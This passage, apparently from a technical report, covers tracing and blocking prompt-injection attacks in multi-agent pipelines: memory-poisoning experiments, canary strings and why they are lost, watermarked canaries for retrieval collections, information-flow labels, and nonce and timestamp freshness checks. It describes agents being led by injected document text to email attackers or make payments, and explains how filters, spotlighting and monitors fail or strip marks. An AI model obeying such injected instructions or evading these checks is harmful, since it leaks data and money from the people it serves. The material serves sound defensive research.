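Wang also tested three defences on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, separately and together. A keyword filter scanned text before an agent wrote it to memory, a second model classified the agent's outgoing tool calls, and spotlighting put markers around outside text to show that it was data. The attack success rate stayed at 100% under all four conditions when the attack was in a tool result or in the two-agent scenario. Spotlighting also reduced GPT-4o-mini's success rate at its legitimate task from 63% to 50%.

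Wang attributes the failures to each defence monitoring a different channel from the one the attack used. This is convincing for the classifier, which examined outgoing calls while the attack arrived in incoming results, but less so for spotlighting. Wang argues that spotlighting marks documents and that the attack arrived in tool results, but the description of the experiment has spotlighting applied to tool results. The explanation also doesn't account for the keyword filter's failure in the two-agent scenario. The filter cannot catch an attack that is already in memory, but in that scenario Agent A writes the attack to memory during the run, through the filter. The attack's wording may not have matched the filter's keywords.

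Wang reports that the same keyword filter stopped all 12 attacks it was tested against in the PDF runs. Six of those runs used GPT-4o-mini and an attack that had succeeded in only one of three runs without a defence, so the filter's contribution there is uncertain. The size of the main defence test is also unclear, because eight runs for every combination of condition, model and scenario would make 128 runs, but Wang counts only 80 attacked runs with a defence.

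Anyone who installs document canaries therefore needs to list every channel through which text can enter, including memory written before the canaries were planted. Those older entries contain no canary, so searching for canaries cannot trace them to a source.

### The time between exposure and harm

GPT-4o-mini usually carried out the attack immediately. The median lag between exposure and the harmful tool call was one step, and the longest was two. GPT-5-mini took three steps on average in the few runs where the attack succeeded. DeepSeek mostly took two or three, but in some runs it finished the legitimate task first and then carried out the attack, up to 12 steps after exposure.

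A monitor that watches an agent for only a few steps after it reads a suspicious document would miss the late attacks. The matching procedure above works at any lag because the code checks every call before the tool runs. The lag matters for an employee who reads alerts, because a lag of one step leaves no time to intervene.

The successful attacks were also hard to detect from the outcome. In Wang's example, the agent sent the correct report to the supervisor and then a second email to the attacker, so a check that only confirmed the report's arrival would have passed. Counting the calls would have helped, because GPT-4o-mini called the email tool an average of 1.26 times in runs where the attack succeeded and 0.57 times in clean runs. In the purchasing pipeline, a second payment for a single invoice is a good reason to stop, whether or not a canary appears.

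Wang looked for an earlier warning by measuring how far each step's wording had drifted from the task description. In the scenario where the attack was already in memory, attacked and clean runs looked the same until the harmful call. A classifier that used this measure and 20 other features did well on scenarios it had seen in training but no better than chance on new ones. Such measurements can help an investigator afterwards but would not have prevented the harm.

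### Tracing the path by shared words

Wang also tried to reconstruct attack paths by matching words in the text. For each outgoing tool argument, the code collected all words and numbers of at least four characters and compared them with earlier tool results and memory contents. It linked the argument to a source if they shared at least three such words, or if the shared words made up at least 20% of the argument. In 22 runs with a successful attack, the method reconstructed all 22 paths and made no false links.

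This is useful because it could work on text in which the operator never planted a string. But each run contained only a few sources, whereas the wholesaler's memory holds entries from several hundred suppliers. Almost any two invoices share the words "invoice", "total" and "payment", so with a threshold of three words, the method would link most messages to most suppliers. A canary avoids this problem because no other document contains it.

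In the example with two emails, the method correctly traced both the legitimate report and the harmful message to the same memory entry. This showed where the content came from, but not which email the attacker had wanted.

### PDF files and the study's other limits

The PDF runs used two kinds of attack, one in ordinary text at the end of the document and one in text hidden from human readers. When both agents used DeepSeek, the attacks succeeded in all six runs. When both used a Claude model, the canary never reached memory. Each combination of model and attack had only three runs, so three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 44%.

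Wang then paired different models. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the memory entry and Claude Haiku read it, Haiku carried out the attack in two of three runs. Wang infers that Claude filters attacks when it writes to memory but not when it reads from it. In the text runs, however, Haiku read an attack from memory 20 times and never carried it out, which does not fit this inference well. Because there were only three runs with the mixed pair, the inference is best treated as a hypothesis. Wang describes it that way at one point but states it more firmly in the conclusions.

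Wang also claims that every model was fully exposed to the attacks, but the study's PDF results contradict this. GPT-5-mini did not call the PDF tool in any of its 18 runs, so the canary never reached it. Wang reports this as a failure to call the tool and leaves the model out of the remaining PDF analysis. An agent that never opens a document will show an attack success rate of zero without having resisted anything, and it will also fail to do its job. Recording whether each run reached the exposed stage distinguishes this failure from resistance.

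The label "executed" can also be wrong. If an agent refuses an attack but quotes the canary in its explanation, the logging program records the attack as a success. Wang checked 22 successful text runs by hand and found no such case, but the results by scenario add up to 49 successes, so the check seems to have covered fewer than half of them.

In every scenario, an agent summarised a document and sent an email, and the attacks were undisguised. The models are also no longer current, since *Beyond the Editing Canvas* was testing Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 by August 2026. The rates for individual models are therefore a poor guide to what an operator would see today, but an operator can repeat the method of recording four separate stages with any model.

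### What a match means in a test and in production

Wang wrote the attacks and so could put the canary inside the hostile instruction. The canary's appearance in an email to the attacker's address was then good evidence that the agent had followed the instruction. This kind of canary suits testing. The wholesaler could upload invoices with harmless test instructions to a copy of its pipeline and find out at which step they disappear.

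In production, the attacker writes the malicious instruction, so the operator cannot put a canary in it. The operator does not know which documents are hostile, or which sentence in a hostile document is the instruction, and can mark only whole documents or sections of them. An alert therefore shows that the agent passed along marked text, but not that the document contained an instruction or that the agent obeyed one.

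Even in a test, a canary can reach an agent that doesn't carry out the attack. In the PDF runs where GPT-4o-mini played both agents and the attack was in ordinary text, the canary reached Agent B every time, but Agent B never carried out the attack. When DeepSeek wrote the memory entry instead, GPT-4o-mini carried out the attack in all three runs. Wang suspects that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word, while GPT-4o-mini rephrased it and made it less explicit.

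In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) come closest to a canary for production use. Their auditing program, NeuroTaint, attaches a unique string to the content a tool returns and looks for that string in the arguments of later tool calls. They note that marking may be impossible when the source is a live web page the defender cannot change. An operator whose own code sits between the page and the agent can still mark the copy the agent receives, as the wholesaler does with its invoices.

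Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 constructed scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of them, content from an untrusted source reached or influenced a later tool call. They sorted these 200 according to the main evidence needed to detect the connection:

| Main evidence | Scenarios | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| The canary itself | 15 | 15 |
| Other text in common | 45 | 45 |
| Similar meaning in different words | 85 | 75 |
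| Similarity to one part of a long source | 15 | 15 |
| Influence on the agent's decision, without any common content | 40 | 37 |

The canary found everything in its own group but was the main evidence in only 7.5% of the scenarios. That share reflects how Cai and colleagues composed the test, not how often a canary would work in a real pipeline. Models often rephrase what they read and may drop the string. The figures do show which kinds of connection a canary cannot detect even when everything works as intended.

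The last row of the table best shows the difference between passing text along and obeying it. In one of these scenarios, a false search result describes a "compliance" procedure, and the agent sends its research results to an outside address. The tool call's arguments contain the research results and the address, but may contain nothing else from the page. A search of the arguments for the page's canary can therefore find nothing, even though the page changed which tool the agent used.

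To detect such cases, Cai and colleagues' NeuroTaint replaces the suspicious source with a neutral placeholder, such as a statement that the search found nothing, and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, the source probably influenced the decision. This answer is the model's judgement, and its stated confidence is not a measured probability. Across all 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint missed 13 real connections and reported 16 false ones. It examines runs only after they have finished, so it can only explain a payment after the agent has made it.

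The wholesaler could copy NeuroTaint's method for handling memory. When an agent stores text, the program saves the labels of its sources in a separate field next to the entry, and restores them when an agent retrieves the entry days later. The model never handles this field, so it cannot leave it out. However, a label may mean only that the document was in the context when the model wrote a summary, whereas a canary in the summary proves that the model copied something from the marked document.

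A test of whether an agent obeyed a stored instruction has to examine the agent's decision directly. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with 288 cases, each run over two sessions. In one example, an imported note tells the agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The test then removes the note and starts a new session in which the user asks for a routine summary. An attack counts as successful only if the agent adopts the attacker's choice in its final work. Quoting or rejecting the instruction does not count, whereas a string search can wrongly label either one a success.

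Across four combinations of agent and model, 59% to 76% of the injected rules that the agent had retained from outside content changed its later decision. On average, in 56% of the eligible cases the agent adopted the attacker's choice, completed the user's task and showed no unusual behaviour. These rates exclude attacks that never entered memory. The first session also made retention more likely, because its task asked the agent to adopt a working convention. Even so, *MemHarmBench* shows that an obeyed instruction may leave little trace. The only visible change in the expense summary is the name of a company, and a canary attached to the original note need not appear near that name.

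*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify the account behind an agent that is causing harm on somebody else's systems. An authorised investigator places a distinctive string, such as a made-up reference code in a support message, where the agent will read it. The investigator then asks the company that hosts the model to search its logs for the string within a short period around that time. A match identifies the session that received the message and the account that paid for it, whether or not the agent obeyed anything in the message.

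After the code holds the email to supplier 305, an employee should read supplier 117's invoice and the memory entry that the text came from to find out why the text ended up in the email. The invoice may contain a hidden instruction, or the payments agent may simply have confused the two suppliers. In the second case, the canary has exposed an ordinary mistake that could have revealed one supplier's prices to another.

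## How markers are lost, and markers built to survive rewriting

The code could hold the email to supplier 305 because the payments agent had copied supplier 117's canary into it. If the agent had paraphrased the same prices, it might have dropped the canary, and the email would have gone out.

### Seven ways to lose the string

Suppose the extracted invoice ends with this sentence and canary (the middle of the canary is omitted here):

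> Pay 4,800 euros into account 60-4417 by 30 June. DOC-9c41…e07b

| What happens | What the text may become |
|---|---|
| Summary | Supplier 117: 4,800 euros, account 60-4417, due 30 June. |
| Paraphrase | The supplier expects 4,800 euros in account 60-4417 by the end of June. |
| Translation | Bitte zahlen Sie bis zum 30. Juni 4.800 Euro auf das Konto 60-4417. |
| Encoding | UGF5IDQsODAw… (the start of the same text in Base64) |
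| Format conversion | The same text, with a line break in the middle of the canary |
| Truncation | Pay 4,800 euros into account 60-4417 by 30 June. DOC-9c |
| Deliberate filtering | Pay 4,800 euros into account 60-4417 by 30 June. |

An exact search finds nothing in any of these results, but an agent that reads them can still pay into the account. If the text is encoded, the agent only has to decode it first.

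Before searching for the canary, the operator's code can undo some changes to the text by decoding Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, and removing line breaks. This only helps with changes the operator has anticipated. If a summary, paraphrase or translation omits the canary, the code can't recover it. A model may keep the canary when it rewrites a sentence, as it might keep an order number, but the operator can't rely on that.

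Most of these losses happen without an attacker. Chocron and colleagues give the examples of speech recognition that mistranscribes a reference code, a browsing agent that summarises a page before its model reads it, and an agent that shortens its own history. Filters can also remove canaries by accident, because a tool that removes passwords from logs may look for any long random string.

When a task outgrows the model's context, the program must cut old text (truncation) or replace it with a summary (compaction). In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested whether an operator's rules, such as a ban on deleting files, were still in the context when the model had to act. He calculated the space available for the task by subtracting fixed text, such as tool descriptions, and the room reserved for the answer from the model's full context size. The rules remained in the context in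 simulated workloads that fitted this space. When the workload moderately exceeded it, simple truncation and running summaries lost the rules in 7 of 10 tests, and under severe overload they lost them in all 10.

Santos-Grueiro did not test canaries, which would probably do worse in summaries because a random string has no meaning for the summariser to preserve. Rewriting can also remove an entry's date. If the program drops the invoice after the payments agent has written "use the new account" into its plan, the plan still influences the agent, but no canary remains in the context.

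### Why documents that call home stay silent

Documents that contact a remote server when opened in a suitable program, such as the beacons described earlier, don't do so in the purchasing pipeline because the fetch tool only extracts their text. Marks in a file's metadata, revision history or embedded objects are usually lost at the same point, as Raz and colleagues note. A mark that has to reach the model must therefore be in the text.

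### Marks hidden in characters and word choice

Raz and colleagues' canary files carry such a mark where a human reader will not notice it. A filter in front of an AI service searches incoming text for the mark and can block the request before the model reads it. For each file, the owner computes a 16-byte identifier:

token = first 16 bytes of HMAC-SHA256(k, file name)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that combines a message with a secret key k, so nobody without the key can produce a valid identifier. Raz and colleagues hide the identifier in four ways:

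- **Spaces:** the encoder replaces ordinary spaces with four other kinds of space that look much the same. Each replacement stores one of four values, so a byte takes four spaces.
- **Invisible characters:** the encoder inserts characters of zero width between visible ones, again using four kinds.
- **Look-alike letters:** a Latin "a" stands for 0 and the identical-looking Cyrillic letter stands for 1. There are 18 such pairs.
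- **Word choice:** a small language model, GPT-2, writes a new document in which the choice of words encodes the identifier.

The filter decodes the first three by collecting the special characters in order, converting them to bytes and looking up the result in the registry. The word-choice method treats the identifier as a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the encoder divides the current interval among the possible next words according to GPT-2's probabilities, then picks the word whose part contains the number. The filter runs the same model over the finished text and follows the same intervals to recover the number. This fails if the encoder and filter use even slightly different settings, or if somebody changes the text.

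Raz and colleagues marked 100 texts with each method, applied one change at a time and counted how many identifiers they could recover:

| Change to the text | Spaces | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters | Word choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, rewrapping lines, changing quotation marks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Converting characters to a standard form | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
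| Collapsing runs of spaces | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Removing invisible characters | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Replacing look-alike letters | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Removing everything outside basic ASCII | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Removing punctuation and capitals | 100% | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Changes almost always left a file's mark fully readable or destroyed it, so repeating the identifier in the same hiding place adds little protection. Combining methods helps more. Marks that combined word choice, invisible characters and look-alike letters survived a chain of targeted removals in 97% of files. When Raz and colleagues added the special spaces as a fourth layer, recovery after the same chain fell to zero, because removing the non-ASCII spaces ran words together and the word-choice decoder could no longer read the text.

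They also ran simulated ransomware that used a language model to examine stolen files. In two defended runs, the filter recognised a canary file, after 63 seconds in one and 113 in the other, and blocked further requests before any encryption began. Each type of canary had only one run, and the malware submitted the text unaltered.

The owner must keep the key, the choice of hiding methods and their settings secret, though Raz and colleagues assume an attacker may know the general methods. With a shared key, the AI service needs the key or a list of valid identifiers. In a second version, the owner signs each identifier and gives the service only a public key, so the two share no secret. The signed mark takes 70 bytes instead of 18, and with the word-choice method alone, the share of files decoded correctly fell from 99% to 82%.

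Paraphrasing defeats every method, but Raz and colleagues argue that it is burdensome for a thief, who would need to run a local model over every stolen file and might destroy the passwords or settings they were after. In the purchasing pipeline, rewriting takes no extra work because it is already the reader agent's job. A hidden mark could show that the invoice reached the reader agent, but it would almost certainly not survive into the three-sentence summary. A visible "DOC-" string might survive because the model can copy it.

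Hidden marks could also interfere with an agent's work. If the encoder replaces the "E" in a German account number with a Cyrillic letter, the bank-details lookup may fail even though the number looks correct. Decoy documents avoid this problem because no agent needs to act on them. The space method needs at least 72 spaces for the shorter identifier, which is more than many invoices or summaries contain.

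### Marks carried by meaning

Chocron and colleagues tried to make marks survive rewriting by putting them in what a text says or how it is arranged. Their method, described in the previous section, traces a harmful agent through a string in a message. When nobody can message the agent, an investigator can plant marked pages where it is likely to go next, for example on the next machines in a network it is searching. A hook on the page records when the agent reads it, so the model company knows which period of its logs to search. If the investigator guesses the route wrongly, the agent never reads the mark and the search finds nothing.

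When agents did not filter their input, Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they put into a conversation and every random identifier they put into server responses to a hacking agent. On ordinary web pages, recovery depended on where the string was and how the agent processed the page before reading it. When a language model extracted the content first, the visible strings they plotted still got through more than 60% of the time, but the plot shows only the top 8 of 30.

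They then put a filter between the hacking agent and the pages it read. The agent, which used the small model Qwen 3.5 9B, had to solve 15 web security puzzles, and the filter was a second copy of the same model:

| Filter | Puzzles solved | Visible identifiers that got through | Identifiers in page metadata that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Removes identifiers, unaware of the marks | 27% | 87% | 24% |
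| Knows about the marks | 9% | 70% | 62% |

The informed filter cut the agent's success to about a fifth, yet most visible identifiers still reached the model. It also let through more of the metadata identifiers than the uninformed filter did, which is hard to explain if knowing the marks simply made it better at removing them. A small model that rewrites every page can easily damage the links and forms the agent needs, so a better filter might remove more marks while disrupting the agent less. Chocron and colleagues do not consider strings safe against a determined operator, because rewriting can remove a string without changing the text's meaning.

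For that case they use what they call semantic canaries, such as the tone of a caller, the topic of a page or its layout. One such property identifies nobody, since many callers are angry. The investigator therefore starts with a long list of ordinary properties, secretly draws k of them at random, and has a language model work them into the text. The model company uses a trained classifier to look for the chosen properties and reports a session if it finds at least m of the k. With k = 5, the results were:

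| Setting | Properties required | Found without rewriting | After general rephrasing | After rewriting by someone who knows the list | Unmarked texts wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking tasks | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Detection in conversations collapsed against someone who knew the list, but detection in web pages hardly changed. Chocron and colleagues explain that a page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and body text, so a filter that changes one passage leaves others intact. But the marked texts in the web and hacking tests were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the marks easier to detect.

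The conversation mark used five properties drawn secretly from a list of 30, and a match required three of the five. To prevent a match, an attacker must remove at least three of the five without knowing which were drawn. An attacker who reliably removes a fixed half of the list has exactly a 50% chance of succeeding, and certainty requires removing 28 of the 30. Rewriting on that scale damages the text. In a version with nine properties, the informed rewriting more than doubled the length of messages and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers, yet the model company still recognised 84.7% of the marked conversations.

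False matches are the larger problem. If 10,000 unrelated web sessions fell within the time window, about 1,060 would match at the rate in the table. Requiring all five properties would reduce this to about 200, but the search would then find only 86.3% of the marked pages. An exact string would produce practically no false matches among the same sessions. A semantic match is therefore a reason to examine a session more closely, but a poor basis for suspending an account without other evidence.

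The wholesaler's mark would also be harder to preserve, because a document canary has to appear in what the model writes, whereas the model company searches the text that enters a model. An invoice's tone and layout would be lost when the model wrote a memory entry listing the supplier, amount, account and due date.

### Canaries in a retrieval collection

Some information has to come through in the model's own wording, because the person looking for it can see only the model's answers. Suppose the wholesaler has a collection of product reports and suspects that a competitor's chatbot uses a stolen copy. The chatbot would probably use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection and adds the best matches to the model's context. The wholesaler cannot inspect the competitor's files, but it can ask the chatbot questions.

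*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) adds meaningless strings to retrieved passages so that an operator can notice when its own chatbot reproduces those passages for a user. An answer that paraphrases the passages raises no alarm. Recognising a stolen collection is a different problem, and it requires a mark that shows up in paraphrased answers.

*Dataset Protection via Watermarked Canaries in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes watermarked canary documents for this purpose. A common type of watermark uses a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and makes the language model that writes the document slightly favour the green ones. If a chatbot retrieves the document, some of this preference can carry over into its answer.

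*Ward* (2024), which watermarks the owner's documents, tests for this preference across many answers. The null hypothesis is that the chatbot's collection does not contain the owner's documents, and the p-value is the probability of a signal at least as strong if that is true. To see why many answers help, assume that half of all words are normally green and that each word is independent. A 40-word answer with 23 green words is weak evidence, because an unmarked answer would have at least that many about 21% of the time. Ten such answers contain 230 green words out of 400, a total that unmarked answers would reach only about 0.16% of the time.

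An owner who accuses the competitor only when the p-value is below 1% will wrongly accuse at most 1% of innocent operators, provided the assumptions hold. One assumption is that the green words can come only from the collection. *Ward* found that questions written with watermarked wording drastically increased false positives. An innocent chatbot could repeat the green words it saw in such a question.

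Another approach plants invented facts. In *SentinelRAG* (2026), the facts concern fictitious entities, so a chatbot is unlikely to mention them unless it has read the collection. This is also a mark carried by meaning, because the fact can survive a change of wording. The owner asks n questions about the invented facts and counts x answers that contain them. If an innocent chatbot gives such an answer with probability p₀, and the answers are independent, the p-value is

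P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(n, i) · p₀ⁱ · (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = x to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n questions. *SentinelRAG* measured p₀ by putting 200 questions to chatbots without the marks, for each combination of collection and model. At most 1.0% of answers were false positives, and the test cautiously assumes 2%. RAG-WM, an earlier method that uses real entities, had false-positive rates of up to 29.0%, because real names also occur together in ordinary documents.

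With 20 questions and p₀ = 2%, three positive answers give a p-value of 0.7%, which is enough for an accusation at the 1% level. If the true rate were 30%, an innocent chatbot would give three or more positive answers 96% of the time, so an owner who used p₀ = 2% by mistake would almost always accuse it.

Drawing the canary at random can remove the need to estimate p₀. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) describes such a test for training data. The owner draws one canary at random from a large set of possible strings and later ranks all the strings by how strongly the model responds to each. Because the draw is random, a canary the model never saw has only a 1% chance of ranking in the top 1%. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a secret choice of word pairs. Neither paper tests retrieval, where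 the owner would also have to ensure that the questions do not favour the real canary.

A mark with a low false-positive rate can still be easy to remove. According to *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protection methods for RAG, adding outside knowledge to the collection reduced the integrity of RAG-WM's watermark from 100% to 46.67%. The wholesaler would also have to keep invented facts away from its own payments agent, which might treat a fictitious supplier as a real one.

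### Labels kept outside the text

Because the operator controls both agents in the purchasing pipeline, it can extend the source labels suggested earlier for memory entries to everything in the pipeline, which the owner of a stolen collection cannot do. In this approach, called information-flow control, the program that runs the agents labels data, copies the labels to everything made from that data, and checks them before an agent acts.

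For an output y that a model produces from inputs x₁ to xₙ, the usual rule for source labels is

labels(y) = labels(x₁) ∪ labels(x₂) ∪ … ∪ labels(xₙ)

The sign ∪ means the output receives every label found on any input. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies such a rule to summaries and paraphrases, so the agent may release a summary of two records only with permission for both. In the running example, the label "supplier 117" stays with the account number through all seven changes in the first table if each change happens inside the operator's program.

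Labels can also track influence when no text is copied. In *SPA* (2026), one model with no access to tools reads untrusted text, and its output carries the combined restrictions of everything it read. If a later step runs only because of that output, the step inherits those restrictions. The program can therefore refuse a payment that an invoice triggered, even if the payment contains no words from the invoice.

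In practice, labels can still miss connections if the program does not follow every route. Cai and colleagues tested FIDES, an agent system that uses such labels, on scenarios they had built for their own tool, NeuroTaint. FIDES detected 17 of the 40 cases in which a source influenced only the agent's decision, and it raised false alarms in 94 of the 140 cases in which nothing had passed from the source to the tool call. The results may favor NeuroTaint because its developers built the test, but the false alarms fit a known weakness of labels.

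The weakness of this rule is that labels accumulate until nearly everything carries all of them and they no longer distinguish anything. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that nobody can yet work out which inputs a model used for a given output, so the program has to assume that the model used all of them. If the payments agent reads a monthly report on 300 suppliers, every sentence it writes afterwards in that context carries 300 labels. A note thanking supplier 117 for its invoice would also have to satisfy the rules for the other 299, and the program would probably hold it.

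Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far a better arrangement of agents can slow this spread. They used no language models. Each simulated task consisted of up to 20 tool calls, some of which introduced a sensitive label, and an agent that received the label kept it for the rest of the task. They measured the loss of usefulness as

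L = tool calls that introduce or carry the sensitive label / all tool calls

This counts calls that a strict policy might block, not those it did. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, sending everything through a central coordinator raised L by about five percentage points compared with an ideal arrangement, in which agents passed data directly to whichever agent needed it. Arranging the agents in a ring raised it by about three points. In both cases, data passed through additional agents, which also picked up the label.

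Adding agents also reduced the loss, because each had its own context, but it gave the operator more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents helped as well. No arrangement eliminated the loss, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that operators also need safe ways to remove labels (declassification).

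The wholesaler could start a new context for every invoice, so that supplier 117's label does not reach work for supplier 305. It would still need a way to remove labels from some values. For instance, ordinary code could compare the account number with the list an employee has verified by telephone and release it for payment only if it matches. Free text is much harder to release safely, because checking it against a list cannot show what else a sentence reveals or what it might lead the next agent to do.

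*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much information an output carries from each source. An output based on 300 suppliers might then have a strong label for one of them and weak labels for the rest. The operator would have to decide how weak a label must be before the program may ignore it, but an account number can do harm even when it makes up a tiny part of the text.

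## How a freshness check works and how long its window should be

Labels and canaries show where text came from, but not whether it is still valid. A freshness check is ordinary code that refuses a message if it is too old or if the pipeline has already used it. For example, it would refuse the copy of the manager's March approval that arrives in June.

Recent agent systems mostly reuse the methods of network protocols.

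### Timestamps, nonces and epochs

*RFC 4120* (Neuman, 2005) describes how version 5 of Kerberos, a system for logging in to services on a network, uses timestamps. A client first obtains a ticket, which is a credential for one service. Anyone listening on the network can copy the ticket, so the client also sends an authenticator containing its name and the current time, encrypted with a key that an eavesdropper does not have. The service decrypts the authenticator and compares the time with its own clock. If they differ by more than an allowed amount, such as five minutes, the service refuses the request. *Clock Skew*, a page in MIT's Kerberos documentation, gives five minutes as the default and explains that the limit stops intruders from using expired tickets by resetting their own clocks.

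An attacker can easily resend a copied message within five minutes, so the service keeps a replay cache of the authenticators it has recently received and refuses any repeats. Timestamps therefore need roughly synchronised clocks and, usually, a store of used values. If a client's clock is too coarse, two genuine requests may carry the same time, and a server that checks this store will wrongly reject the second as a replay.

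Some systems have no clock they can trust. This is a known problem in remote attestation, where a device sends a verifier signed evidence about its software. The IETF's *RFC 9334*, a 2023 architecture for remote attestation, describes two alternatives to timestamps. The first is a nonce, a value that is accepted only once. The verifier sends the device an unpredictable nonce, and the device includes it in the signed evidence. If the right nonce comes back, the device must have signed the evidence after the verifier sent the nonce. The device needs no clock, but the exchange takes an extra round trip, and the verifier must remember each nonce until it comes back. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) describes nonces as the common method in current attestation.

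In several of the agent systems below, the sender chooses the nonce. The receiver can use such a nonce to detect repeated messages but not to tell how old a message is, so each message also needs a timestamp.

The IETF's second alternative is an epoch identifier. A central distributor sends a new identifier to everyone from time to time, senders include the latest one in their messages, and receivers compare it with their own. Only the distributor needs a clock, and the amount each receiver must store does not grow with the number of senders. Because a message may be in transit when the identifier changes, receivers should also accept a few recent identifiers. An attacker who can alter the distributor's messages can keep everyone in an old epoch indefinitely. Protecting the messages against alteration prevents this, but the attacker may still be able to delay them.

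For agents, changing the epoch when the relevant state changes is often more useful than changing it at regular intervals. Suppose the wholesaler keeps a counter for each supplier and raises supplier 117's from 6 to 7 when that supplier's bank account changes. The payment tool can then refuse any approval issued under 6, even one that is ten seconds old. The tool must have a reliable way to get the current number, or it will keep accepting approvals issued under the old one.

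### The rule for accepting a message

Suppose every approval has to pass through a gateway, a program between the payments agent and the payment tool. When the manager approves an invoice, the approval program adds the time t and a random nonce n, and signs the whole message. The gateway accepts it only if all of the following hold:

1. The signature is valid for the content, t and n together.
2. The age of the message satisfies −s ≤ now − t ≤ W + s.
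3. n is not in N, the gateway's store of nonces it has already accepted.

W is the freshness window and s is the allowance for differences between the two clocks. The age can be negative because the manager's clock may run ahead. If it is 20 seconds fast, a new approval appears to come from 20 seconds in the future.

Each condition stops a different misuse of the March approval. With a one-day window, the age check rejects the copy that arrives in June. The nonce check rejects a copy that arrives an hour after the original. The signature stops anyone from moving the approval to another invoice, if the signed content includes the invoice number, supplier, amount and account. An approval containing only "4,800 euros approved" would fit any invoice for that amount.

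A date outside the signature doesn't prove when an approval was issued, because anyone with a copy of the March approval could change the date to one in June and the signature would still be valid. A date that the model writes into a summary is no better, because the model may have copied it from the invoice, where the supplier chose it. The signature must also cover any nonce. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) point out in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* that an attacker could otherwise attach a new nonce to an old authorisation and pass the check.

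Even a signed date may describe the wrong event. The IETF warns that a device may sign values long after it generated them. If the wholesaler's bank-details service signs today's answer but takes the account number from a copy it stored in January, the signature is two seconds old and the information is five months old. In the nonce version of the check, the verifier can allow for this by adding the two ages:

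(time since the verifier sent the nonce) + (age of the value when the device signed it) < threshold

The second number comes from the device, so the sum is only as reliable as the device's report.

A system can also collect a nonce and then fail to check it. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes this flaw in reference code for verifying evidence from a security chip. The code checked the signature and the software measurements but never compared the nonce with the one it had sent. Genuine evidence replayed byte for byte into a new session therefore passed. After a patch and a new policy rule, the same evidence passed in its original session and failed in the new one. A test with forged signatures would not have exposed the gap, because the replayed signature was genuine.

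The gateway also has to look up and store the nonce in a single operation. Otherwise, two copies of a message that arrive together can both pass the lookup before either nonce is stored. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, avoids this with a shared store that adds a nonce only if it is absent. Its gateway checks the time and signature before the nonce, so that people can't fill the store with nonces from unsigned messages.

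Accidental replays need different treatment. Suppose the gateway pays an invoice but its reply gets lost, and the payments agent's program sends the same request again. Refusing the repeat prevents a double payment but doesn't show whether the first request went through. Neuman gives two solutions for Kerberos. The client can create a new authenticator for each retry, or the server can recognise the duplicate and resend its first reply. For payments the second is much safer, since a retry with a new nonce could pay the invoice twice.

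### How many nonces to remember

The gateway can delete a nonce once the age check would refuse the message anyway. If the sender's clock is ahead, the gateway may accept a message at age −s. A copy will remain acceptable until age W + s, so the gateway has to keep the nonce for

(W + s) − (−s) = W + 2s

With W = 300 seconds and s = 30 seconds, the gateway keeps each nonce for 360 seconds. At 200 requests a second, the store holds 200 × 360 = 72,000 entries. If the gateway deleted nonces after 300 seconds, it could accept a copy of a message from a sender whose clock runs fast during the remaining 60 seconds.

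*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) estimated the memory needed for windows of 5 to 300 seconds at 10,000 requests a second. The store peaked at about 12 MB, and the paper concludes that it stays small because its size depends on peak concurrency. But the test lasted only ten seconds, so even with the 300-second window the store never held more than ten seconds of requests, or about 100,000 entries at 120 bytes each. In continuous operation, a 300-second window would hold three million entries and take up about 360 MB, which is 30 times the reported figure but still easy for a server to manage. At 120 bytes per entry, the wholesaler's 72,000 entries would need less than 9 MB.

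Losing the stored records is a bigger problem than keeping them, because a gateway that restarts with an empty store will accept copies of messages it has already processed. Neuman requires a Kerberos server that has lost its records to reject every request until the old ones can no longer pass the time check. Under that rule, the gateway above would process no payments for six minutes.

*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a way to avoid the wait. Its broker, a program that controls coding agents' access to tools, writes each nonce to disk before it accepts the request. It also refuses requests signed before it started. The second rule alone would leave a gap, because the broker accepts timestamps up to one second ahead of its clock. A request accepted just before a restart could therefore carry a time just after it and be replayed. The nonces on disk let the broker recognize and refuse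 that replay. By default the broker refuses requests more than 30 seconds old, compared with 300 seconds in *aiAuthZ*.

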